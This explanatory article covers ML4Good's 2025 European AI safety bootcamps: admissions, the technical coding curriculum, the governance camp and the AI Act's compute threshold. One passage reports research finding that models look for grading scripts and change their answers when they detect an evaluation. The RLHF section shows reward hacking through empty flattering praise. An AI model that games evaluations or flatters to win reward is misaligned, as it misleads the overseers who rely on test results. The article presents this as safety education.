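# ML4Good's 2025 European AI safety bootcamps: West Europe, Central Europe and Governance Europe

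## The 2025 camps and how people got in

ML4Good is a non-profit project that runs bootcamps for people who want to work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems through research, engineering or policy. About twenty participants live and study together for a week or more, and ML4Good covers room, board and tuition. In spring 2025 it invited applications for three ten-day camps in Europe. West Europe and Central Europe were technical camps built around coding exercises in deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks. Governance Europe was ML4Good's first camp on AI governance, the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI.

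### From a French camp to a network

The ML4Good camps grew out of EffiSciences, a French non-profit that began in January 2022 and worked on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who now directs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris, led the early camps and lists the design of the programme among his teaching work. CeSIA counts the creation of the camps as the start of its own work, so both organisations appear in accounts of the camps' origin.

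Much of the public information about how the camps were run comes from Carolina Oliveira, one of ML4Good's two full-time staff in 2025, who described the organisation at length in an interview. It was recorded before July 2025, since she spoke of the governance camp as still to come, and published after she had left. Oliveira was not there at the beginning, but she said the founder, whom she did not name, spent 2022 trying hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp to find what got people into AI safety for the long term. By her account, the bootcamp was the most cost-effective way to get people to commit full-time, and ML4Good has concentrated on it since.

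EffiSciences' own figures from mid-2023 support most of what she says. *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, counted 16 of the 36 participants in the first two French camps as highly involved in the field. Two educational hackathons drew about 150 students, three of whom became highly involved. Talks reached about 250 students, of whom roughly ten were still in contact. The hackathons cost around €12,000, or €4,000 per highly involved person. The two camps cost some €32,000, at about €900 per participant, or €2,000 per highly involved person.

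The gap between 44% and 2% probably makes the camps look more effective than they were, because it reflects the audience as well as the format. Someone who gives up ten days to study AI safety in a country lodge is likely to be keen already, whereas one of the hackathons was also an assignment in a university AI course. "Highly involved" was also a broad category that included people who were writing blog posts or still studying, as well as those in internships. EffiSciences published no count for online courses. The closest evidence comes from its four self-study groups of five people, most of them former camp participants. The groups that met remotely struggled to schedule meetings and soon gave them up, and some members lost the time or motivation to continue alone.

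Dana and colleagues thought a camp's effect comes mostly from getting people started in AI safety, and much less from how much machine learning they learn. They also advised other organisers to optimise for a very small number of people, recognisable in advance by exceptional ability or motivation. An organisation that believes this will want small, selected groups and will care a good deal about what applicants intend to do afterwards.

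The format spread quickly. A group in Lausanne that spun off from the first French camp ran a Swiss one in February 2023, and EffiSciences helped organisers in Germany set up another. By March 2025 ML4Good's host countries also included the UK, Brazil and Colombia, and Oliveira expected twelve camps that year. The first camps had mainly served students, but by 2025 ML4Good was also looking for people with work experience. Oliveira said this was because the board had come to expect advanced AI sooner and wanted people who could contribute right away, and because professionals are easier to place in jobs outside academia. The shift continued in September 2026, when ML4Good and a partner, EquiStamp, ran a five-day residential seminar in East Sussex for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes the seminar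 as a deliberate attempt to reach people with little or no earlier contact with AI safety events.

### The three camps

Oliveira, posting as carolinaollive, announced the 2025 round in two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited resources. *ML4Good West & Central Europe* (carolinaollive, 2025) opened applications for the two technical camps on 12 March. On 16 May, *ML4G is launching its first ever Governance bootcamp!* (carolinaollive, 2025) invited people of any professional background to apply to the governance camp. The details below are as announced in these posts.

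| Camp | Dates in 2025 | Application deadline | Intended participants | Prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Europe | 16–26 May | 31 March | Residents of 19 listed countries in western, southern and northern Europe, including the UK | Some coding experience |
| Central Europe | 6–16 June | 31 March | Residents of 21 listed countries in central, eastern and south-eastern Europe, including the Baltic states | Some coding experience |
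| Governance Europe | 17–27 July | 21 May | People living anywhere in Europe | High motivation to contribute to AI safety; no technical knowledge |

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum had nineteen days to apply for a technical camp but only five for the governance camp, which was announced on the day the West Europe camp was due to begin. Five days is short for a camp that hoped to attract newcomers, though the application form took less than an hour. Oliveira named recruitment as one of ML4Good's main difficulties. The organisation wanted motivated people from outside its existing circle but had not worked out where to find them or what to tell them, and Forum posts mostly reach people already in that circle.

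The requirement of "some coding experience" was lower than for a UK camp in spring 2024, when ML4Good had asked for "relatively strong coding experience". The governance camp did not require any, although Oliveira said that some technical background would help. She had in mind people at think tanks, people with experience of government or AI governance, and "super-connectors".

### Countries on the list, and Germany

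ML4Good told applicants to the technical camps to choose a camp based on their country of residence. Anyone who lived in two countries, for instance by studying in one and spending the rest of the year in the other, was to name both. ML4Good later explained, in its spring 2026 form, that each camp serves the region where it takes place, partly to reduce travel and partly to build local connections and communities.

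ML4Good had different eligibility rules for earlier European camps. For a March camp with an application deadline of 15 September 2024, it accepted only residents of EU countries and Norway. The two 2025 lists included the UK, Switzerland, Ukraine, Russia, Belarus and four western Balkan countries outside the EU (Albania, Bosnia, North Macedonia and Serbia).

The lists also left out Germany, the most populous country in the European Union, as well as Montenegro, Kosovo and Liechtenstein. A reader asked under the announcement whether the West Europe camp was open to people from Germany. ML4Good replied that it would accept them, and that a separate German camp by the end of the year was "still to be decided". The possible German camp is the most likely explanation for the omission, since it gave ML4Good less reason to put Germany on a regional list. But the reply appeared in a comment thread,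 and a German applicant who read only the lists could reasonably have concluded that neither camp was open to them.

ML4Good kept separate western and central camps in spring 2026, but invited people from all over Europe to that summer's European camps, including one in the UK.

### Whether there was a UK camp in 2025

No public record shows ML4Good announcing or holding a UK camp in 2025. A UK camp ran from 28 March to 7 April 2024, and ML4Good advertised a second for 31 August to 10 September 2024, along with a German camp from 23 September to 3 October. Undated mentions of "UK and Germany" summer camps refer to the latter two camps and are easy to misdate to 2025. The next UK camp on record is a technical one dated 2–10 September 2026.

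Oliveira's figure of twelve camps for 2025 could include some that attracted little notice, so the lack of a record doesn't prove there was no UK camp. She did say that renting space in the UK is very expensive. Either way, UK residents were eligible for both the West Europe and Governance Europe camps.

### The written form

Admission began with an online form. For the technical camps, the form asked about communication skills, technical skills and experience with AI safety, though applicants did not need to be strong in all of them. ML4Good estimated that it would take 30 minutes to an hour and capped every answer at 750 characters (roughly 120 words). Applicants could skip questions that did not apply. ML4Good also told them not to worry about typos or grammar because it cared more about substance than style, which made sense for camps run in English for people from some forty countries.

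For some years ML4Good selected participants by written application alone, and this worked well enough. Then language models became good at writing applications. Oliveira said the growing share of machine-written text made candidates harder to assess, especially on genuine motivation, the quality ML4Good most wanted to find, because a model can fake it. The form asked applicants to explain in at most 120 words why they wanted to work on AI safety, a task well suited to a chatbot. ML4Good responded by adding an interview. According to Oliveira, people read every application and no AI took part in the selection.

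The instructions at the top of the 2025 form contain no rule on AI-written answers. In the spring 2026 form, ML4Good asked applicants to "avoid LLM outputs" (large language model outputs) and said that bullet points were fine, since it wanted to see their own thinking in whatever form came naturally. By the summer, it also warned that it would reject any application with AI-written content.

It is unclear how far ML4Good can enforce this. It is hard to tell who wrote a short answer in bullet points, and both 2026 forms linked to the full list of questions so that applicants could prepare, which also makes it easy to paste them into a model. Letting applicants write in bullet points may do more good than the threat, because someone who worries about their English has less reason to ask a chatbot for help if rough notes are enough.

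### The interview and the odds

The interview lasted about 15 minutes and had three or four questions, mainly about the candidate's motivation, plans and intentions. ML4Good used it to catch what the written form could miss. Technical background counted for less, even for the technical camps. This fits the view at EffiSciences that a camp's main effect is to start people working on AI safety, since a good programmer who didn't intend to do that would take up a place to no effect. Oliveira described the interview as current practice in the first half of 2025, so it very probably applied to that round of camps.

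She also said that about 130 to 150 people typically applied, ML4Good interviewed around 40 of them, and about 20 got a place. That is an admission rate of 13% to 15%. The written form eliminated 90 to 110 people, and the interview eliminated about 20, half of those who reached it. The written answers therefore still accounted for most rejections, despite the doubts that had led ML4Good to add interviews. One plausible reason is time. Forty 15-minute interviews take ten hours, whereas interviewing every applicant would take 32 to 38 hours per camp, and ML4Good ran a dozen camps a year with two full-time staff.

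These figures describe an average round of applications, and ML4Good has published no separate numbers for West Europe, Central Europe or Governance Europe. Oliveira said that the totals varied with the region and its mix of students and professionals. The 13–15% rate assumes that each pool of 130 to 150 applicants was for a single camp of 20. Her account seems to describe it that way, but the two technical camps shared a form and a deadline, and if one pool had supplied both, the odds would have been about twice as good. The average is an even weaker guide for the governance camp, which had a five-day window and no predecessor.

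### Between acceptance and arrival

Successful applicants received a guide with the schedule and practical information, and joined a Slack workspace where they could start talking. Applicants had to agree in advance to spend 10 to 20 hours on preparatory study, and ML4Good warned on the form for the earlier March camp that anyone who skipped this could lose their place to someone else. Oliveira said that participants also committed to filling in surveys after the camp, which ML4Good uses to measure its impact. Nobody signed a contract for any of this, and she thought requiring signatures would only make more work.

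Participants paid for their own travel, but those who could not otherwise afford to come could apply for up to €180 each in support. That is enough for many journeys within a region, but not for every flight from Iceland or Cyprus, both of which were on the lists.

A ten-day camp also takes up a full working week and at least one weekend, and Oliveira noted that students sometimes could not get away. Some people who were offered a place never took it up, and ML4Good later made a separate form for them, *Autumn '26 Re-application*. They use it to report what they have worked on or studied since they first applied and to confirm that they know they "cannot do anything else during the bootcamp".

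## Working through the ten-day technical camp

Participants had little time for anything else during a camp. At the UK camp in March 2024, activities ran from 9am to 9pm on most days, according to a participant's account, *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*. ML4Good then reduced the programme, and sessions at the next UK camp, in September 2024, ended at 7:30pm. A camp in Singapore in September 2025 kept the same hours. ML4Good has not published a timetable for West Europe or Central Europe, but the shorter day is more likely for both.

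ML4Good announced the same programme for both technical camps. The coding projects were to include building the language model GPT-2 from scratch, implementing and running reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and trying interpretability techniques, which are ways to find out what a neural network computes internally. Alongside these, there would be talks, workshops and discussions on evaluations, risk models and governance. Participants would then have an afternoon of literature review, a two-and-a-half-day project, and career planning with one-on-one mentoring. ML4Good used much the same wording for its Colombian camp and said it updated the programme between camps, so the announcement is more reliable for the general outline than for any particular lesson.

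The September 2024 timetable in *ML4Good AI safety bootcamp experience report* shows roughly how much coding fits into a day. Two hours of lectures, usually one technical and one conceptual, were followed by 90 minutes of work on Jupyter notebooks, which mix explanation with code for the reader to complete. The afternoon had another lecture, a workshop, and discussions or questions to the teaching assistants. Participants could work on the notebooks alone or in pairs. *ML4G 2.0*, ML4Good's undated public collection of exercises, has normal and hard versions of several notebooks, which helps when beginners and software engineers attend the same camp. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* reports that the camp had five teaching assistants for 25 participants.

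### Building GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is far weaker than current models but has the same basic design. According to *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, its smallest version will run on a free Google Colab account. "From scratch" normally means writing the model's layers in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. People then load OpenAI's published weights into their own code or train a much smaller model, since training the original would take too long. The worked examples below, both here and for RLHF and interpretability, illustrate the techniques and are not records of the 2025 lessons.

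A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers, and adds to it a second list of the same length that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and each step adds its result to the vectors it received.

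Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the model computes a query, a key and a value, and stacks them into the matrices Q, K and V. The output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions, with one row per query and one column per key. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output at each position is the weighted average of the values. The number d is the length of a query. GPT-2 small has 12 parallel attention heads with queries of length 64, so it divides the scores by √d = 8. Without this division, the scores would tend to be so large that softmax would put nearly all the weight on a single token.

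GPT-2 also needs a causal mask, which stops each position from using later ones. Suppose the text is "The cat sat", and the scaled scores at "cat" are 1 for "The", 2 for "cat" and 4 for "sat". Softmax alone would give them weights of 4%, 11% and 84%, but "sat" is the word the model has to predict at "cat", so it should have no weight there. The mask replaces the score for "sat" with minus infinity, so softmax gives it a weight of zero and the other two weights become 27% and 73%.

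The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and compresses them back to 768. After the last layer, the model compares each vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to get a score, or logit, for each token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

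Counting the parameters is a quick check on the code. In each layer, attention uses four matrices of 768 × 768 (for queries, keys, values and output), and the feed-forward step uses two of 768 × 3,072, which hold as many weights as eight 768 × 768 matrices. That makes 12 × 768², or about 7.1 million weights per layer, and 84.9 million for 12 layers. The token embeddings add 50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million, and the embeddings for 1,024 positions add 0.8 million. The total is 124.3 million, and small terms (biases and normalisation) bring it to 124.4 million. A participant who gets 163 million has probably created a separate output matrix instead of reusing the token embedding table, as GPT-2 does.

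Leaving out the mask doesn't change the parameter count, because the mask has no parameters, and it doesn't cause an error message. The symptom is a training loss that is too low. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, and a properly trained GPT-2 small stays at around 3 on ordinary web text, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. Without the mask, the loss can fall towards zero, since the model only has to copy the token at the next position. The model then writes badly, because at the end of a text there is no next token to copy.

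This symptom appears only in a model trained without the mask. If the participant has loaded OpenAI's weights, which were trained with the mask, leaving it out makes the loss worse. In both cases, the participant can test the mask by changing the last word of the input and checking that the predictions at earlier positions stay exactly the same.

### Training on human preferences

GPT-2 predicts likely text, so it may follow a question with another question. A rule for what makes an answer good is hard to write down, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. The RLHF Book, by machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that RLHF emerged mainly to deal with problems that are hard to specify in this way.

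The method starts with preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a person's choice between them. A second network, the reward model, learns to score each answer. If the preferred answer gets a score of r₁ and the other gets r₂, the reward model's loss on the pair is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

If the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The reward model then gives the person's choice a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the person had chosen the other answer, the probability would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would have pushed the scores much harder in the opposite direction. The loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same loss, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself.

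The language model then generates answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. On its own, this would push the model towards whatever answers the reward model scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake. So the training objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model, equal to a constant β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become.

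If people tended to prefer polite answers, the reward model might learn to add points for praise wherever it appears. A useful answer might then score 2.0, and one that repeats "Great question!" twenty times might score 5.0. The original model would almost never write the repetitive answer, so the logarithm might be 40 for that answer and about zero for the useful one. With β at 0.1, the penalty would lower the repetitive answer's score to 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0, and the useful answer would score higher. With β at 0.02, the repetitive answer would still score 4.2, and the model would learn to produce empty praise.

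A larger β helps only partly, because it also limits the improvements that training was meant to bring. It also does little to prevent an answer that flatters the user once, in fluent prose the original model might have written anyway. The penalty therefore discourages strange outputs more effectively than plausible bad ones, which are also harder for a person to spot.

A participant can see all of this on a small model, using a simple rule or an existing classifier instead of human raters. Lambert notes that the field has since expanded to include a broader range of post-training techniques, so the exercise covers only the core of current practice.

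### Looking inside the model

In its 2025 posts, ML4Good promised "various interpretability techniques on GPT models" but did not name them. The collection of exercises has notebooks on transformer interpretability and on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, an early French curriculum, lists the logit lens and probing. Both techniques are simple enough to try on GPT-2 in one session.

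The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. GPT-2 turns the vector from its last layer into next-token probabilities. The lens applies the same conversion to the vectors from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the lens might show common words at layer 3, assorted city names at layer 8 and "Paris" at layer 11. That would suggest the model narrows down its answer gradually.

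An unreadable result at layer 3 would be harder to interpret, because the information could be missing or the layer could hold it in a form that the last layer's conversion does not fit. A course at Northeastern University assigns a 2023 paper by Belrose and colleagues that reduces this problem with a learned conversion. It also assigns a 2024 paper by Wendler and colleagues, who applied the logit lens to multilingual models and found that the models often pass through English in their middle layers. Anthropic's J-Lens generalises the method by adding a matrix, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* confirmed that it gives exactly the same result as the logit lens when that matrix changes nothing.

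Probing tests whether a layer contains particular information. A participant might run 1,000 sentences through GPT-2, half of them in the past tense, and save the vectors from layer 6. They would train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a sentence is in the past tense using 800 of the vectors, then test it on the other 200. If it classifies 190 correctly, the layer 6 vectors contain some information that separates the two groups.

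The probe may have found something other than tense. If most of the past-tense sentences contain "yesterday", it may have detected that word. A powerful probe can also learn to work out tense itself instead of reading it from GPT-2. One way to check is to give every word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If it does nearly as well as the tense probe, the tense score mostly reflects the probe's own ability to learn.

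Even a clean result does not prove that GPT-2 uses the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms of neural networks, but a probe shows only a correlation with the network's internal state. To test for use, the participant could remove the direction the probe relies on from the vectors and see whether GPT-2 starts choosing different verb forms. A change would be evidence that the model uses the direction. If nothing changed, the model might ignore the direction or hold the same information elsewhere. This matters for anyone who hopes to catch a deceptive model with a probe, because the probe could score highly on a set of test lies by detecting their topic or style.

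### Evaluations, risk models and governance

Participants at the 2024 German camp spent about half their time on non-technical work, mostly in discussion groups, according to *Reflections on ML4Good*. Topics included scalable oversight (how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check) and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Oliveira told her interviewer, Gaspar, that ML4Good had added governance and other non-coding topics to its technical camps so that participants could make informed choices about what to do.

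The 2025 topics are connected. A risk model describes how an AI system could cause serious harm, for example by helping an attacker break into a power grid. An evaluation tests for a step in that process, such as whether the system can find and exploit a software flaw. A low score is reassuring only if the test brought out what the system can do, and it is often unclear whether it did. Corporate and international governance determine who has to act when an evaluation finds a dangerous capability.

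The doubt grew during 2025. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that models search for grading scripts during tests and adjust their answers when they detect an evaluation. The rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 1–2% in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. That September, participants at the Singapore camp were already doing projects on the subject.

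The Singapore camp mixed lectures, coding and discussion in proportions that varied by day, and the first day was mostly hands-on. *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* describes a course apparently organised around the first three chapters of the *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook by CeSIA, which participants had to read beforehand. Outside speakers covered governance and starting new organisations. The European camps held earlier that year, in May and June, could well have used the same book, but no public account of them confirms it.

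### The literature review, the project and the plan afterwards

Participants had an afternoon for a literature review on a topic of their choice. In March 2024, they worked in groups and presented what they found. An afternoon is long enough to read two or three papers and see where their conclusions differ, which helps when choosing a project.

ML4Good announced two and a half days for the project in 2025. Participants at both 2024 UK camps reported a day and a half, and the Singapore camp allowed about two days, or ten hours of work. At the Singapore camp's pace, two and a half days would be 12 to 13 hours. That is enough time to test a probe on a new question or draft a short policy analysis, but participants probably won't finish a project that needs new data or a long training run.

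Many projects were not research. In Singapore, a large group of participants worked on ways to hold one another to their plans for fellowships and community building. The others worked on governance, evaluation awareness, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and control (keeping an AI system safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm). One pair studied the interpretability of language models that also process speech.

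A web search found no write-up of a project from West Europe or Central Europe. Participants may have put code or papers online without mentioning ML4Good, and a dozen hours of project work often produces nothing people would want to publish. The closest thing to a participant's account of the 2025 round is a comment under the March 2024 account by someone who had "just attended the ML4Good France 2025". The commenter said that the account was still accurate and that ML4Good had updated the curriculum, but didn't name the camp, so the comment is weak evidence about West Europe in particular.

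In the last days, participants planned what they would do next. At the September 2024 camp, they set goals, discussed careers one-on-one and committed to specific actions. One writing group that resulted wrote the published account of that camp. In Singapore, each participant discussed a career plan with an assigned partner and got feedback from the instructors. In March 2024, participants were paired at random on arrival as "accountability buddies".

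### From the first curriculum to 2025, and ARENA

The early French curriculum covered nine days after an arrival day. It began with two days of general deep learning, in which participants built ResNet, an image-recognition network, and wrote their own optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. They also attacked networks with altered images and planted a backdoor in one. Participants spent all of the third day on GPT-2. Experiments on language models, reinforcement learning and interpretability followed, then a day on the safety literature and two days for choosing and carrying out a project.

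That plan had no session on RLHF, evaluations or governance, though EffiSciences promised talks on AI's possible harms to society. In its announcement for March 2024, ML4Good still highlighted ResNet and BERT, a 2018 language model. It set aside seven days for deep learning and concepts, and three for the safety literature and careers. By 2025, all the coding projects it named concerned GPT-style models. The camp had grown by only a day since the French version, so the new topics probably took time from image networks and coding in general.

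ML4Good adapted some of its exercises directly from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a longer course in London. Participants at different camps have called the material a simplified version, a lighter version or a curated subset of ARENA's. The table compares the programmes, using the details announced for ARENA's September 2025 course.

| | Early French curriculum | West and Central Europe, 2025 | ARENA, September 2025 |
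|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Nine days | Ten days | Four to five weeks |
| Coding | Image networks, optimisers, GPT-2, reinforcement learning, interpretability | GPT-2, RLHF, interpretability | All of these, plus building evaluations and AI agents |
| Governance | No session in the daily plan | Talks, workshops and discussions | No chapter |
| Project | About a day and a half, after choosing a topic | Two and a half days | One week |

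The difference in depth between ML4Good and ARENA is larger than their dates suggest. ML4Good's September 2024 timetable has eight and a half hours a day, or at most 85 hours over ten days. If half of that was technical, as in Germany, participants got a little over 40 hours of technical teaching and practice. An earlier round of ARENA was planned for at least 240 hours and included eight days on transformers and interpretability alone. ARENA participants also learn to build a benchmark and test current models on it, whereas ML4Good listed evaluations among its talks and discussions.

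ARENA, which trains people to do the engineering for technical safety research, asks for good Python, some university mathematics and a coding test. It also prefers applicants who have a solid understanding of how they might best contribute to technical AI safety. At an ML4Good camp, some coding experience was enough to apply, and participants spent part of the last few days working out how they might best contribute.

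## Working through the governance camp

Governance Europe was the first camp ML4Good designed for people who want to contribute to AI safety through policy. In the announcement, carolinaollive listed five activities and said ML4Good was adapting the structure of its technical camps to governance, communication and strategy. ML4Good has not published a timetable, and no participant or teacher appears to have written publicly about the July 2025 camp, so the sample exercises below are illustrations rather than records of the camp.

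### The five activities

The first activity was workshops on governance frameworks and threat models. A governance framework is a set of rules or commitments, such as the EU's AI Act of 2024 or a company's safety policy. Threat models are much like the risk models at the technical camps. Oliveira said participants would learn some of the history of the AI Act and how other parts of the world were governing AI.

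An obvious exercise is to test a framework against a threat. The European Commission published guidance on the AI Act on 18 July 2025, the second day of the camp as announced. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), companies with the most advanced models would have to evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and misuse. A group studying model theft could sort these duties by whether they help before the theft, as cybersecurity does, or after it, as incident reporting does. The resulting one-page map of the law would show at least one gap, because none of these duties recovers the stolen copy.

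Strategy sessions and policy analysis discussions came next. Policy analysis compares ways to reach a goal, while strategy involves choosing which of them a person or organisation with limited time should push for. ML4Good did not say whether participants would write anything down, such as a short recommendation with reasons.

The third activity was communication training and public speaking practice. Oliveira mentioned workshops on how to talk to lawmakers, the general public and others. An official drafting an amendment wants to know which words to change, while a radio listener wants to know why the issue matters. Participants presumably gave at least a short talk. Speakers tend to drop qualifications in short talks, so "this model might help an attacker" easily becomes "this model helps attackers". Those who have practised in front of critical colleagues are more likely to notice the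 change.

The fourth activity, planning, red-teaming and carrying out a project, is the most likely to have left a finished product. Red-teaming a plan means looking for ways it could fail before starting work on it. Suppose a participant plans a briefing asking a national ministry to change a number in the AI Act. A colleague might point out that the Commission can change that number itself, so the briefing should either go to the Commission or ask the ministry to press it for the change. ML4Good did not announce how long the governance projects would last.

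The last activity was personal career advice and mentorship. It probably came in the final days and ended in a plan, as at the technical camps.

### What the camp took from the technical curriculum

When Oliveira gave her interview, ML4Good was still writing the camp's curriculum, and she could not describe a typical day. She said that about 40% of the curriculum was based on the technical one, that the camp would be in France, and that Charbel-Raphaël Segerie would teach. Segerie had designed the original programme and researched RLHF and interpretability, so he was well placed to judge what people who don't code could skip.

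Oliveira's figure of 40% amounts to four days of a ten-day camp, but not necessarily four days of machine learning. The technical camps included enough other material for ML4Good to fill all four days without using a coding notebook. The figure is equally compatible with ML4Good having brought over several lectures on transformers and RLHF.

Reusing older material had practical advantages. ML4Good had only two months between the announcement and the camp, and teachers had already taught the material to many groups. The material also gave policy people some of the vocabulary of the engineers whose work they hoped to influence.

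The risk for people without a technical background depends on how ML4Good adapted the material. Many of them would have been unable to do an exercise that requires working PyTorch code. After a lecture without the code and mathematics, they could talk about interpretability without knowing how little a successful probe proves. That could do some harm in a meeting with a lawmaker who takes them for experts. The mix of participants made the material harder to adapt, because someone from a think tank might know the AI Act well but not how a model is trained, while a newcomer might know neither.

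A sensible way to judge each piece of technical material is by whether it could change a policy decision. Learning to write a causal mask probably wouldn't change one, but learning that a low evaluation score may reflect a weak test could, as could learning to estimate training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model.

### An illustration: the AI Act's compute threshold

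The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for models with high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The calculation below shows how to check a model against that threshold. There is no record of ML4Good teaching this calculation in July 2025.

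A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When a model reads a token, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. This estimate leaves out some of the work in the attention steps, but it is close enough for most purposes.

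Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 3.6 times the threshold. Changing the inputs shows how much can be inferred from the number of parameters alone.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 400 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
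| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 70 billion | 30 trillion | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 400 billion, of which each token uses 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |

A 70-billion-parameter model can be above the threshold while one with 400 billion is below it, so a policy paper that treats "large models" and "models above the threshold" as the same thing will misclassify some of them. The last row is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. Its developer could truthfully advertise 400 billion parameters, but only the 40 billion used for each token belong in the formula. The law also counts cumulative compute. If the 400-billion-parameter model in the second row were trained for another 10²⁴ operations, its total would be 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

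Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. In July 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider could contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it did not present a systemic risk. The Commission could also designate models as presenting systemic risk. The duties took effect on 2 August, six days after the camp's announced last day.

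The threshold was already in dispute. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 30 July that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can amend the figure by a delegated act, which updates details of an existing law.

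The case for raising the threshold is that computing power gets cheaper, so more models cross a fixed line and regulators have to divide their attention among them. But training methods improve too, and a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations today is likely to be more capable than one that used the same amount in 2023. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt today's model, even though it may be more dangerous than the models the original threshold was meant to cover. Someone who knows only that the number is "outdated" could easily assume it should go up.

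In April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes only delays, which move the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. The threshold is therefore probably still 10²⁵, but anyone who relies on it should check the amended text.

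Exceeding it now has heavier consequences. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

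### Governance becomes a regular track

In 2026 ML4Good shortened its camps to eight days and split them into a technical track and a Governance & Strategy track. The second was for people who wanted to contribute through policy, strategy, operations, media or field-building (bringing more people and organisations into AI safety). For the spring, ML4Good announced four technical camps, as well as governance camps in South Africa and Europe. It announced four European camps for September and October, two of which were governance camps, both in France.

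In 2025 ML4Good had asked governance applicants mainly for high motivation, but by summer 2026 it was encouraging applications from people who had already taken a first step into AI safety, such as a course or extensive reading. Teachers can then spend less time on introductory material, which matters more in a shorter camp.

One participant, a mid-career project manager with no background in machine learning, published an account of the May 2026 camp in Lyon and called it "a bit technical, more conceptual". The technical sessions covered how companies train language models, how transformers work, evaluations, and AI control. The writer found them easier to follow than feared, and left able to read papers about transformers, though participants did not build one. The account tells others without a technical background to expect more reading than building.

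The policy sessions in Lyon covered the AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, two American state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act), and a federal executive order of December 2025 aimed at overriding state rules. Participants also discussed compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling computing power. Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, came up in several sessions. The writer, who had expected everyone to favour regulation, found lawyers, former consultants and policy researchers, among others, openly disagreeing about timelines, which interventions matter, and whether the field leans too heavily on one philosophical tradition.

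Participants in Lyon spent the final day and a half on projects of their own choice. The writer used the time to apply for fellowships and start writing the account. The writer doesn't mention red-teaming project plans or training in public speaking, both of which ML4Good had announced for the first camp. This is weak evidence that ML4Good had dropped them, since a short personal post will leave things out. The Lyon programme also doesn't show what participants studied in July 2025, before the executive order or Mythos existed.

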